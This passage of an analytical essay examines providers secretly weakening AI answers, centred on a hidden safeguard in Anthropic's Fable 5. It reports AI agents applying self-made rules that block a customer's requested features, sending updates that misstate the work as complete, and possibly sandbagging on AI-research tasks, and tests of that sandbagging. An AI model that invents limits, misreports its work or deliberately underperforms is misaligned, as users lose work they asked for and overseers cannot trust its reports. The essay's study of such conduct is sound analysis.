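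Email is closer to covert degradation, because a server can accept a message and then silently discard it. The IETF accepts that operators do this, since most bulk mail is unwanted and a reply can confirm to a spammer that an address exists. But it also calls the practice "extremely dangerous", because people rely on mail being either delivered or returned. It says servers should silently delete a message only when there is "very high confidence" that it is seriously fraudulent, risky or otherwise inappropriate. A filter that was wrong about 36% of the messages it deleted would fall far short of that standard.

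Social networks have gone furthest with secrecy. A shadow ban is a restriction on a user's posts that the user cannot detect. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, explains that platforms may hide restrictions for much the same reason Anthropic gave, which is that a spammer who learns of one can open a new account or work out by trial and error how the filter works. He contrasts the view that a platform administers rules, so people who may have broken them are entitled to know and to appeal, with the view that the platform is in a security conflict with opponents and would be foolish to warn them.

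Each view fits some users. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) takes the security view of trolls and finds it ridiculous that the EU's Digital Services Act makes sites explain their decisions to them. The Act requires platforms to give reasons when they make a post less visible, but it exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Legislators thus accepted secrecy for bulk commercial deception, where honest mistakes should be relatively uncommon, but not for ordinary users. When X argued in the Mekić case that explaining its decisions would be disproportionate, the court found no general exception of that kind in the Act.

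YouTube's experience suggests another reason to be careful with the comparison, because secrecy there also protected the company from criticism. Until 2018, users usually couldn't tell which of their videos had lost advertising revenue. Leerssen reports that once YouTube began to disclose this for each video, many users saw inconsistency and discrimination in its decisions and protested.

A weakened answer also differs from these practices because the person who receives it goes on to use it. A shadow-banned user loses readers, and the sender of a deleted email gets no reply, but the engineer builds the weakened answer into her own work.

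### Withholding details or misleading the user

The email standard makes a useful distinction between withholding information and giving a false impression. Mail servers have a function that lets one person ask whether another person's address exists, and spammers want the answers. The IETF lets operators switch this function off for security, but the server must then return a neutral code that nobody could mistake for a successful or unsuccessful check.

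An AI provider can likewise keep its classifier's thresholds, training examples and warning signs secret and still tell the user that a weaker model answered. It can also follow Stripe and use one general message for several causes, which makes each notice less informative to someone probing the system. The probing argument supports this kind of secrecy well, but the law may limit it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that in a separate data protection case Mekić won an order requiring X to explain the automated decision against him, including its "reputation scores", with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

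Withholding details does not remove the problem entirely, because users can still tell from the notice that a request crossed the boundary. A provider that finds this unacceptable could instead remove people from the model, ban accounts, or admit only approved users, as Mowshowitz suggests. All of these have drawbacks. Determined groups get round bans, and an approved list tends to favour large organisations over people like Ready. But none of these options requires the provider to pass off a worse answer as the best the model can do.

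But Mowshowitz also argues that every AI company already inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see, mostly through training, so the dispute is only about degree. This argument has some merit, but a hidden serving-time safeguard, unlike a training-time limit, withholds a better answer from selected people and relies on their not finding out.

Misleading the user is easiest to defend when the provider has strong evidence about who is asking. Suppose investigators have traced an account to a group that is building a dangerous system, and 90% of the account's requests are true targets. With the error rates used above, only about one flagged request in 80,000 would be innocent. Banning the account might send the group to a new one that nobody has traced. The investigators could still have the wrong account, so somebody would need to check their work. Anthropic mentioned no such investigation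 when it described its June safeguard, which restricted requests based on their subject, regardless of who sent them.

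## The case for telling users, at each answer or once in advance

People who reject hidden limits disagree about what a provider should do instead. Some want a notice with every restricted answer. Others think a general notice is enough, at least when the limit is trained into the model. Anthropic's June safeguard came with a general notice and still caused an outcry. In November the company again relied on a general notice, for a limit trained into Fable 5.2.

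### What an ordinary-looking answer implies

An engineer who gets an answer from Fable 5 with no warning will reasonably assume it is the best Fable 5 can do. If the provider has weakened the answer, the provider has misled her, even if every sentence in it is true.

Anthropic had accepted this argument in writing before it released Fable 5. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it aims for in training, the company wrote that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Claude should not engage in deceptive sandbagging, which means giving a worse answer on purpose "while implying that this is the best it can do" (a clause Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it has to be open about not helping.

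Part of Anthropic's reasoning is specific to AI. In a passage reproduced in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company argues that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them, both about the world and about the systems themselves. A secretly weakened answer gives a false impression of the system, even if the answer's claims about the world are correct.

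Anthropic did tell people in the system card. *Claude's Constitution* promises that the company will be open, for example in system cards, about where Claude's behaviour departs from its intentions, and a general notice can fulfil that promise. But the clause on sandbagging concerns the individual reply. The disclosure was also easy to miss in a 319-page document. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post written the day after the launch, points out that Anthropic's announcement listed the areas its classifiers covered, left out AI development, and promised to inform users of every fallback. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden limits.

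OpenAI has a similar rule in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The rule, "Do not lie", covers lies of omission, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. OpenAI ranks a good answer as the best outcome, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie and, last, the release of confidential information. By that ranking, a provider that doesn't want to help the engineer should refuse openly.

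The ranking does allow some lies. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks whether the model knows a use for three chemicals mixed in a particular order, hoping to confirm a weapon recipe. Refusing would confirm it, so in the approved reply the model claims not to know of any use. OpenAI accepts the probing argument in this case, but it expects such prompts to be extremely rare in normal use and to come mostly from people trying to trick the model. Anthropic aimed its June safeguard at a whole field of work, so it could mislead people who were not trying to trick anyone.

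"Do not lie" is also only a default, so OpenAI or a business building on its models can override it with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells its chatbot, Fred, to lie or deflect if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves a reply in which Fred says it isn't sure. OpenAI warns that misleading people with a model's output may violate its usage policies, but it still expects the model to obey such instructions.

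### What the user does next

Honesty is a reason not to hide limits from users, even when nobody is harmed. But people also act on the answers they get, so hidden limits can harm them. For questions where the model is uncertain, OpenAI separately ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and ranks a confident wrong answer last.

A notice can help the engineer even though it doesn't improve the answer. Suppose she loses eight hours if she follows a wrong diagnosis, and a two-hour check would catch any mistake. If the service is right 80% of the time, she loses 1.6 hours on average by following its advice unchecked, so the check isn't worth it. If the provider has weakened the service and it is right only 60% of the time, she loses 3.2 hours on average without the check, so she should check. With a notice, she would know to do this and would save 1.2 hours on average. These figures are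 invented, and the benefit disappears if the weakening is mild. At 76% accuracy, the average loss is 1.92 hours, so she should skip the check with or without a notice.

A notice also lets the user contest the restriction, rephrase the request or go to a competitor. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Interconnects, and a customer who doesn't know which answers the provider has weakened can't judge whether it is worth the extra money.

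One user who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported that, after the reversal, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 while the user was examining doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was so good that the user would not have known without the notice. This supports both sides of the argument, because the notice exposed a questionable flag that the user could not have discovered alone, but the user also seems to have lost little. The post also raises the worry that a provider could gradually widen a hidden safeguard. Users might notice a general decline without knowing whether the safeguard was the cause.

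Researchers could suffer more lasting damage. Suppose a team asks an assistant to write code for two training methods, then compares the methods. If a hidden safeguard weakens the code for one, the comparison will favour the other, and the team may publish a false result that others build on. Anthropic never said it would plant errors, but a less efficient implementation would be enough to reverse a close comparison.

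Breunig had a milder problem of this kind in his own experiments, though he does not attribute it to a safeguard. An offhand remark could lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without telling him, and he then had to find the changes and rerun the experiment. He had similar trouble with other companies' models. Researchers who use AI assistants already have to guard against silent changes, and a hidden safeguard would add changes that the provider intended.

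### Doubt and self-interest

The June safeguard affected some researchers before it had weakened any of their answers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger it, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5.

Mowshowitz considered this kind of doubt worse than the restriction. He asked what would happen if people worried about 3% of their requests, a hundred times the share that Anthropic expected to affect. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field. After the reversal, he praised Anthropic for acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore trust.

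Lambert also called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". Safety researchers usually apply the word "misaligned" to a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of their main worries is a model that sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability. A user who receives a secretly weakened answer is in much the same position as the user of a sandbagging model, except that the company caused the underperformance.

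One objection to the argument from trust is that people began to doubt Fable 5 because Anthropic disclosed the safeguard. A company that said nothing would have kept their confidence, but only for as long as the secret held. Employees would know about it, and after a leak users would wonder what else the company had not mentioned. Until then, users would trust answers that they would have checked if they had known about the safeguard.

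Critics also feared that a provider could use hidden limits to favour its own business. Lambert thought the June measure looked far more like a way to protect Anthropic's competitive position than a safety policy. In a post quoted by Goldman, Dean Ball wrote that it raised the status of the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. None of this establishes the company's motive, and Breunig sees no reason why it could not have acted from both safety concerns and commercial interest.

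Secrecy makes a provider's self-interest harder to check. Rivals who are openly refused help can count the refusals, publish them and complain to a regulator, but those who are secretly given worse answers may conclude that the product is disappointing. The range of possible targets is also wide. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, forbid customers to develop competing products, which they define to include training any machine-learning model. A per-answer notice would not remove the conflict of interest, but it would let outsiders see how the provider was resolving it.

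### Promises about training

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec mostly describe what the companies train their models to do. Forethought argues that such documents give users little assurance if a provider can change a model's behaviour afterwards. Anthropic could successfully train Claude never to sandbag, then apply a steering vector that weakens its answers on one subject. The company would have kept its promise about training, but users asking about that subject would still get worse answers.

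Forethought thinks the June safeguard plausibly broke the constitution. On a narrow reading, though, the constitution's clause on sandbagging covers only what Claude chooses to do, and leaves Anthropic free to interfere with the result.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it explains that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product". It does commit to never using system messages, its term for the instructions it adds to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. In the Spec it also promises further transparency when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways. But it doesn't promise a notice with each affected answer, and its commitment on system messages doesn't cover steering vectors or adapters. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles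 but does not require them to.

Forethought is more concerned that a provider could use the same methods to make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question, or to make an impartial one favour a particular company or government. Governments have pressed social networks to hide or promote certain kinds of speech, and Forethought expects they could press AI companies in the same way once the companies have the tools.

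One proposal is a pledge, in which a company promises not to secretly use interventions that change answers only under certain conditions, and to prominently announce any it does use. An employee who found a secret intervention could then report it as a broken promise. Another proposal is a system spec, which would describe how the whole service behaves, including the software around the model. A company could achieve much the same thing by declaring that its existing model spec applies to every deployment.

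The pledge would not necessarily require a company to notify users at each answer. Anthropic disclosed the June safeguard, so the clearest breach would have been putting the disclosure somewhere obscure. A company could put the same text at the top of its launch announcement and still leave users unsure whether a given answer was affected. A system spec that included the constitution's clause on sandbagging would be stricter, because it would apply to every answer and to everything that had shaped it. Either document would also need a promise to announce changes, or the company could quietly abandon it. Forethought describes the protection as rather weak and wants outside verification to follow.

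Anthropic's statement about Fable 5.2 resembles the pledge but appears to cover less. The company wrote that it does not alter "these capabilities" while serving the model. In the passage Breunig quotes, that phrase directly follows the list of abilities that the training changes had not affected, so the assurance is most naturally read as applying only to those abilities.

### When a general notice might be enough

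In its June apology, which Willison reproduces, Anthropic told developers, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." One can reasonably argue that the company did not owe users a notice with every answer about the training-time limit in Fable 5.2.

Every model is bad at something, and nobody expects a warning with each answer. A model that never learned to write excellent kernels is doing its best when it writes mediocre ones, so it isn't concealing a skill and it satisfies the constitution's clause on sandbagging. But the provider chose the weakness, and customers would want to know that before they pay, when a general notice can reach them.

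This defence doesn't cover the June safeguard, because Fable 5 could have given a better answer and Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so. The defence also assumes that customers can tell whether the notice applies to their work.

The engineer's choice about whether to check an answer shows why that matters. Suppose the provider announces that it weakens 0.03% of answers, and she has no reason to think hers are unusual. Her average loss from following an answer unchecked rises by less than two seconds, so she carries on as before. Now suppose she learns that the provider weakens 30% of her own requests but can't tell which. Her average loss rises to 2.08 hours, and it becomes worth checking every answer. Over ten answers, the totals would be:

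| What the engineer knows | What she does | Average time lost over ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the weakening | Checks none | 20.8 hours |
| That 30% of her answers are weakened | Checks all ten | 20 hours |
| Which three are weakened | Checks those three | 17.2 hours |

In this example, the general notice gives her less than a quarter of the benefit of per-answer notices, even though it is far more specific than the one Anthropic published in June.

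A training-time limit affects every request in the restricted area, so a user who knows that her work falls inside it can check every answer or choose another model. If the boundary is clear, a general notice is as useful to her as a notice on each answer. Anthropic described the boundary more helpfully in November than in June. For example, it said that the limit doesn't affect interpretability, one of the fields where researchers had been unsure. But the line between ordinary machine-learning research and improving a model's architecture remains vague, so the notice is much less useful to people who work near it.

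The announcement also did little to help users interpret a bad answer. When people accused Claude of sabotage in late November, Breunig found screenshots and secondhand accounts but no full records that others could use to reproduce the problem. He suggests that some of the suspicion arises because companies now train models to continue without asking questions. A user who dislikes a choice the model made without asking may see it as incompetence or sabotage. Someone who has read that the provider limited the model's research skills has one more reason to suspect the provider. Asking the model doesn't help, because it almost always apologises when confronted, even if it made a good choice.

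A limit announced in advance can feel much like a hidden one to a user who has just received a bad answer. The announcement is more useful earlier, when she is choosing a model.

### What notices cost and leave unsettled

Per-answer notices also have drawbacks. They help people probe a safeguard, and a provider may respond by flagging more harmless requests. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised Fable 5 but thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Users may also stop reading notices that appear too often.

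The critics ask providers to tell users when software has deliberately weakened an answer. When a classifier flags a request and other software then weakens the answer, the provider's systems already hold the information that a notice would need. Disclosing this is much easier than explaining every weak answer, which no provider could do, because models often fail for reasons that nobody has identified.

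Some cases fall in between. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts part of it, possibly without the user knowing. The company can foresee that some answers will suffer, but it isn't trying to make them worse. The argument from reliance applies here almost as strongly as it does to a safeguard, because a user who knew about the cut could repeat the missing details. The argument from self-dealing hardly applies. A disclosure rule limited to deliberate weakening would miss these cases, but basing the rule on reliance would require it to cover many ordinary technical compromises.

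Better notices would not satisfy everyone. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that the secrecy and the withholding of the latest capabilities from AI research would each probably have caused an uproar alone. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Jeremy Howard, whose complaint Willison quotes in full, does not want to slow down self-improving AI and would rather open it up to everyone. He objected mainly to the power Anthropic would have if it could use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried, and a notice would not reduce that advantage.

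Lambert wants people to have models they can modify and control themselves. Someone who runs an openly available model on her own computers can inspect the software around it, so she doesn't have to rely on a provider to tell her about serving-time interventions. She would still need the developer to tell her about any limits it built in during training.

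## What user complaints and company post-mortems show

People who use a hosted assistant depend on the provider to disclose serving-time interventions. If the provider doesn't, users may still notice that the answers have got worse and discuss it online. Users have complained many times since 2023 that ChatGPT or Claude had declined. They were often right that something had changed, but much less often right about the cause.

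### An early dispute over GPT-4

In the first half of 2023, many users thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of the model. In the first version of the paper, accuracy on one task, saying whether a number was prime, fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

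All the numbers in that test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) also tested composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. A model that always answers "prime" gets full marks on a list of primes without doing any arithmetic, so a change in its default guess can look like a collapse in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar problem in the coding test, where the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those answers as failures even if the code was correct.

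Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test. The June version scored 51%, down from 84% for the earlier version and about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. Users had noticed a real change, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a change in behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt) doesn't establish a loss of capability (what it can do with a suitable one).

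A serving-time intervention changes a model's behaviour without changing what it can do, so proof that GPT-4 could still do the task would not have ruled out covert degradation. But the drop in performance was not evidence of covert degradation, because ordinary updates also change behaviour.

### Faults that Anthropic confirmed

User complaints have been most reliable about faults that a company later traced and explained. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such faults, covering six changes.

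| Change | When | What users saw | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Weaker answers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured chips | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray foreign characters, broken code | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty selection of the next token | 26 August to 5 September 2025, later for Opus 3 | Intermittently poor answers | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and probably to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
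| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | A less intelligent assistant | Users who kept the default |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse code | 3% loss on one evaluation |

Complaints about the first bug began in early August 2025. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic at first could not tell them from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late that month. It confirmed two of the bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, five weeks after the first appeared.

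The first bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made the problem far more common. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could get several bad answers in a row while a colleague saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The bug in token selection was even harder to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

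The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it had missed the problems for too long. The company had relied mainly on benchmarks, safety tests and trials on small groups of users. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the benchmarks did not show the decline that users described. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems had occurred.

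A fault of this size is easy to miss. Suppose it lowers the accuracy of affected answers from 80% to 60%. If it reaches 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points. An engineer comparing answers from before and after would need more than a million graded answers from each period to see a drop three times the standard error. If the fault reached 16% of requests, about 2,800 from each period would be enough. For 0.03% of traffic, the share that Anthropic expected its hidden June safeguard to affect, the same calculation gives about 800 million. General monitoring has almost no chance of finding something so rare, but an auditor who tests only the affected topic could find it far more easily.

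The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were in the software around the model, and each affected different people at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic started investigating the complaints in early March and published its explanation on 23 April.

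The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says that two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce and that finding the cause took over a week. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. A user who saw only one of these symptoms had little reason to connect it with the other. Weeks of internal testing found no drop in quality from the word limits. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation.

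The lower reasoning effort was unusual because Anthropic had announced it in the product. After people complained, the company added a notice at startup and a selector for the effort level, but most users stayed on the default. Some users who thought Claude had become less intelligent could therefore have fixed the problem themselves.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Many users suspected at the time that Anthropic had weakened the model to save money or to free computing power for Mythos, its next model. Anthropic denied both. Axios also mentions the theory that nothing had declined, and that people had got used to the model and begun to notice its flaws. The post-mortem counts against this as a full explanation, since three changes had made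 the tool worse. It doesn't support the theory about Mythos, although the default reasoning effort was a deliberate compromise between quality and speed.

Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. But identifying the causes required engineers with access to the code, the deployment history and the servers, and the public has only the company's account of what they found.

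As part of that account, Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it never intentionally degraded quality "as a result of demand or other factors", and in April 2026 it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later it released Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard. The April statement may well have been true when Anthropic made it, but it did not protect users from a later change of policy.

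### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

Users can sometimes measure a change that the provider has not explained. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) collects measurements from people who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex CLI, the company's command-line coding tool. Between 12 and 19 July, the average time to complete a request rose from about 18 seconds to 59. The slowest tenth of requests went from taking at least 33 seconds to at least 154.

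Other users found that the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, had shrunk from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. Vaughan calls this a silent cut and contrasts both figures with the 1.05 million tokens in OpenAI's published specification. A smaller window doesn't affect short questions, but in a long coding session the tool has to drop or condense earlier material sooner and may lose a decision the model made an hour before.

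On 12 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex work, announced changes to make the model "more efficient across the board", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Users would use up their allowance more slowly as a result. In the same post, Sottiaux said OpenAI was temporarily lifting a five-hour usage limit for paying subscribers.

That general notice of an efficiency change doesn't tell users whether their answers will be worse. "More efficient" could mean that OpenAI found a cheaper way to do the same calculations, or that the model would reason for less time before answering. Removing a usage limit also encourages people to send more requests, which could slow a service down even if the model doesn't change. Vaughan traces the delays and the smaller window to a shared cause in Codex's infrastructure.

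Neither measurement shows how much the model was reasoning. Counting the reasoning tokens that OpenAI bills for would be more direct, but a lower count is ambiguous too, because the model may have learned to reach the right answer in fewer steps. Checking for a loss of quality would require running the same tasks before and after the change, and few users save a set of tasks in advance. The July episode confirms that users can detect a change in something they can count, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI knowingly made answers worse.

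### Routing by topic

In late September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen the older model GPT-4o noticed that the tone shifted when they wrote about their feelings, and worked out that another model was answering. OpenAI had announced early that month that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained within days that OpenAI was testing a safety router that could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked, so users had to suspect a switch before they could learn about it.

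OpenAI meant the replacement to handle such conversations with more care, so it did not consider this covert degradation. Many subscribers disagreed because they had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth. Whether quality fell depended on what the user wanted. Still, the episode shows that ordinary use can expose topic-conditional treatment. The subject was common, the two models wrote in noticeably different styles, and the people affected knew the old one well. A safeguard that made the same model's technical advice slightly worse without changing its style would give users none of these clues.

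Users had less to work out when cybersecurity requests were switched to other models in 2026. OpenAI warned in its documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released that February, that requests that looked like risky security work might go to the older GPT-5.2. At first only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a message about the switch, and OpenAI promised to extend it to the others. Anthropic named the replacement model from the start when Fable 5 handed over a cybersecurity request.

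Anthropic now treats AI development in a similar way. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), on a German site for IT professionals, describes the documentation for software that calls Claude directly. A blocked request ends with a refusal and the category frontier_llm, and Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger a block. A developer who receives that code knows immediately what happened. Without a code, the developer can rule out other interference only if the provider reports every intervention.

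### The sabotage claims of November 2026

Anthropic's disclosures did not prevent new suspicion. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, founder of the start-up MagicPath and a former Anthropic contractor, wrote that Claude models used for research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the post had nearly 3 million views. Schirano also released DoNotSabotage, an add-on that sends such work to models from OpenAI or Google.

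A developer who posts as Astropulse said he had been sceptical and tried a comparison. He showed pictures from two image models trained on his own work. He had built one with Claude's help and trained it for 24,000 steps (updates to the model's weights). The other, which he had built with Google's Gemini Neon, gave better results after 4,000 steps. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects. It reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched", and he said that removing Claude's changes made one program 1.6 times faster.

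The third prominent accusation came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) describes the excerpts from logs and messages that Kozloski published. In October, a Keeper engineer asked Claude to test every preference members had stated about looks, including skin tone. Five days later, the company's machine-learning lead asked Claude to add ethnicity to the company's model of attraction, and Claude agreed. An hour later, a sub-agent, a separate copy of the model working on part of the job, labelled ethnicity a protected trait and blocked its use unless leadership approved. Another sub-agent soon extended the block to skin tone.

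The effects went beyond skin tone. In one test, a member asked for light skin and blue eyes, and the system discarded the whole entry. Keeper estimated that the system had silently dropped the preferences of about 6.5% of the members who had written preferences about looks. Kozloski also accused Claude of damaging a model that estimates IQ, but said Keeper was still assembling the evidence.

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied on X that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He acknowledged June's hidden safeguard and the training-time limit in Fable 5.2, and said people were sharing screenshots of an outdated system card. He said many of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. He said this also happened outside machine learning, and in Opus 5.5, which did not have the training changes.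 He advised users to have Claude list its own rules and delete the unnecessary ones, and asked for session IDs so Anthropic could investigate.

### Two runs, an audit and an apology

Astropulse compared only one run from each assistant. The worse model had six times as many training steps, which makes the gap look striking, but its size means little until we know how widely such results vary. Training a model involves random starting values and many choices about data and settings, so two attempts with the same assistant can turn out very differently. If Claude and Gemini were equally good at the job, Claude's result would still be worse about half the time.

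Repeated runs would help. Suppose he had built five models with each assistant from the same instructions, and all five of Claude's had come out worse than all five of Gemini's. If the assistants were equally good, the chance of that result would be 1 in 252. That would be solid evidence of a difference, though not of its cause.

*刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes some ordinary faults from the audit. Claude reportedly ignored an instruction to save its numerical representations of the text labels, so the program recalculated them at every step. That wastes time but shouldn't make the pictures worse. The program also repeated gradient accumulation four to six times per step. This technique, which is standard on computers with little memory, combines several small batches of data into one update. It slows each step but can also put more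 data into it, so the two step counts may not measure the same amount of training. The remaining fault was more serious. Claude had frozen the part of the model that responds to text, although the instructions forbade it, and this could have hurt quality.

An expert might find any of these in a colleague's code. To conclude that they were deliberate, we would need to know how often the auditor finds similar choices in honest work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Gemini would report suspicious choices in 90% of sabotaged projects and 60% of honest ones. Its report would then multiply the odds of sabotage by only 1.5. A fairer audit would mix code from Claude, Gemini and human programmers and hide who wrote what. That would also reduce the problem of using a competitor's product as the auditor.

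A confession from the model is weaker evidence still. Schirano said that Claude, when confronted, would admit "it was a mistake" without explaining it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Breunig suggests pretending to be angry after the model has done good work, and expects it to admit fault then too. If a model apologises whether or not it did anything wrong, its apology isn't evidence that it did. A model also can't normally inspect a steering vector or adapter that its provider has applied to it. Denials are weak evidence for the same reasons. When an analyst asked Claude during the April complaints whether Anthropic had secretly weakened it, Claude answered that the most extreme version of the story overstated what had happened, which was roughly right, though Claude was in no position to know.

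### What full logs could add

Kozloski's evidence is better than a screenshot because it covers a decision over several weeks. If the excerpts are accurate, Claude overrode an explicit request and left Keeper's leaders misinformed. On 22 October, it removed the mention of skin tone from a shortened update to them. On 19 November, it drafted another update saying that all stated preferences were working.

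Overcaution explains the block on ethnicity and its extension to skin tone well, but it explains the misleading updates less well, since an overcautious assistant would probably draw attention to its rule. Poor communication between sub-agents is another possible explanation. At one point Claude told an engineer to keep the skin-tone preferences while a sub-agent was removing them. This could be deceit, or one part of the system may not have known what another was doing.

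Kozloski chose the excerpts, though he has offered to show independent researchers the material by live screenshare. Complete logs would let them see what each sub-agent had read before it acted, and whether a stray remark or an earlier instruction had prompted the rule. They could also replay the task from the same starting point and count how often the rule reappeared.

Kozloski's own interpretation is that Claude invented the rule during the job, which would not be covert degradation because that requires a decision by the provider. A customer's logs could not rule out such a decision, since they would not record a hidden instruction or a steering vector. Anthropic could look up a session ID and see whether any safeguard had acted on the requests, but outsiders would have to trust its answer or persuade it to let somebody else check.

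### Repeated runs

Within days of Schirano's post, Du (2026) ran a more systematic test. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* describes giving Claude Code the same tasks with different introductions. One version contained only the task. A second added that the code would become training data for a new model, and a third also added that no human would review it.

In the main task, Claude had to write kernels that ran faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. In the first experiment, on eight model designs, the success rate fell from 92% with the plain introduction to 69% with the strongest one. When Du extended the experiment to 36 designs, the gap shrank to 7%. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) gives a confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better, so there may have been no difference. Claude also did worse with the introduction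 that mentioned only training data than with the stronger one, which is hard to explain as simple sabotage.

The time limit was one problem with the first result, because it could make slow work look like bad work. Sessions had 20 minutes, and 39% of those with the strongest introduction ran out of time, compared with 5% of the plain ones. Seven of the interrupted sessions had saved a kernel, and five of those kernels passed the test.

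The first result spread more widely than the correction. Faisal's article of 29 November still cited 189 sessions in which performance fell, apparently from an earlier version of the study. By then the full set had reached 295 sessions and Du had called the quality gap inconclusive.

The increase in effort was more consistent. In a second task, Claude had to find a bug Du had planted in a small program for training language models. It succeeded in all 81 sessions, but took an average of 5.7 turns with the strongest introduction instead of 4.8. Du suggests it may have been checking its work more carefully. Extra work is hard to reconcile with sandbagging, although customers may still pay for it.

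Du tested only Opus 5.5, so the results are weak evidence about Fable 5.2. Comments in one of the test files also revealed the purpose of the study, and Claude may have read them. A more basic limit is that all the tasks involved machine learning. If a safeguard triggered by the subject had weakened the answers equally under every introduction, the comparison would not have shown it. A reader on Hacker News asked whether Claude would behave the same way on work unrelated to AI if told that nobody would check the result. Du's experiment did not include that control.

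## How researchers measured throttling by internet providers

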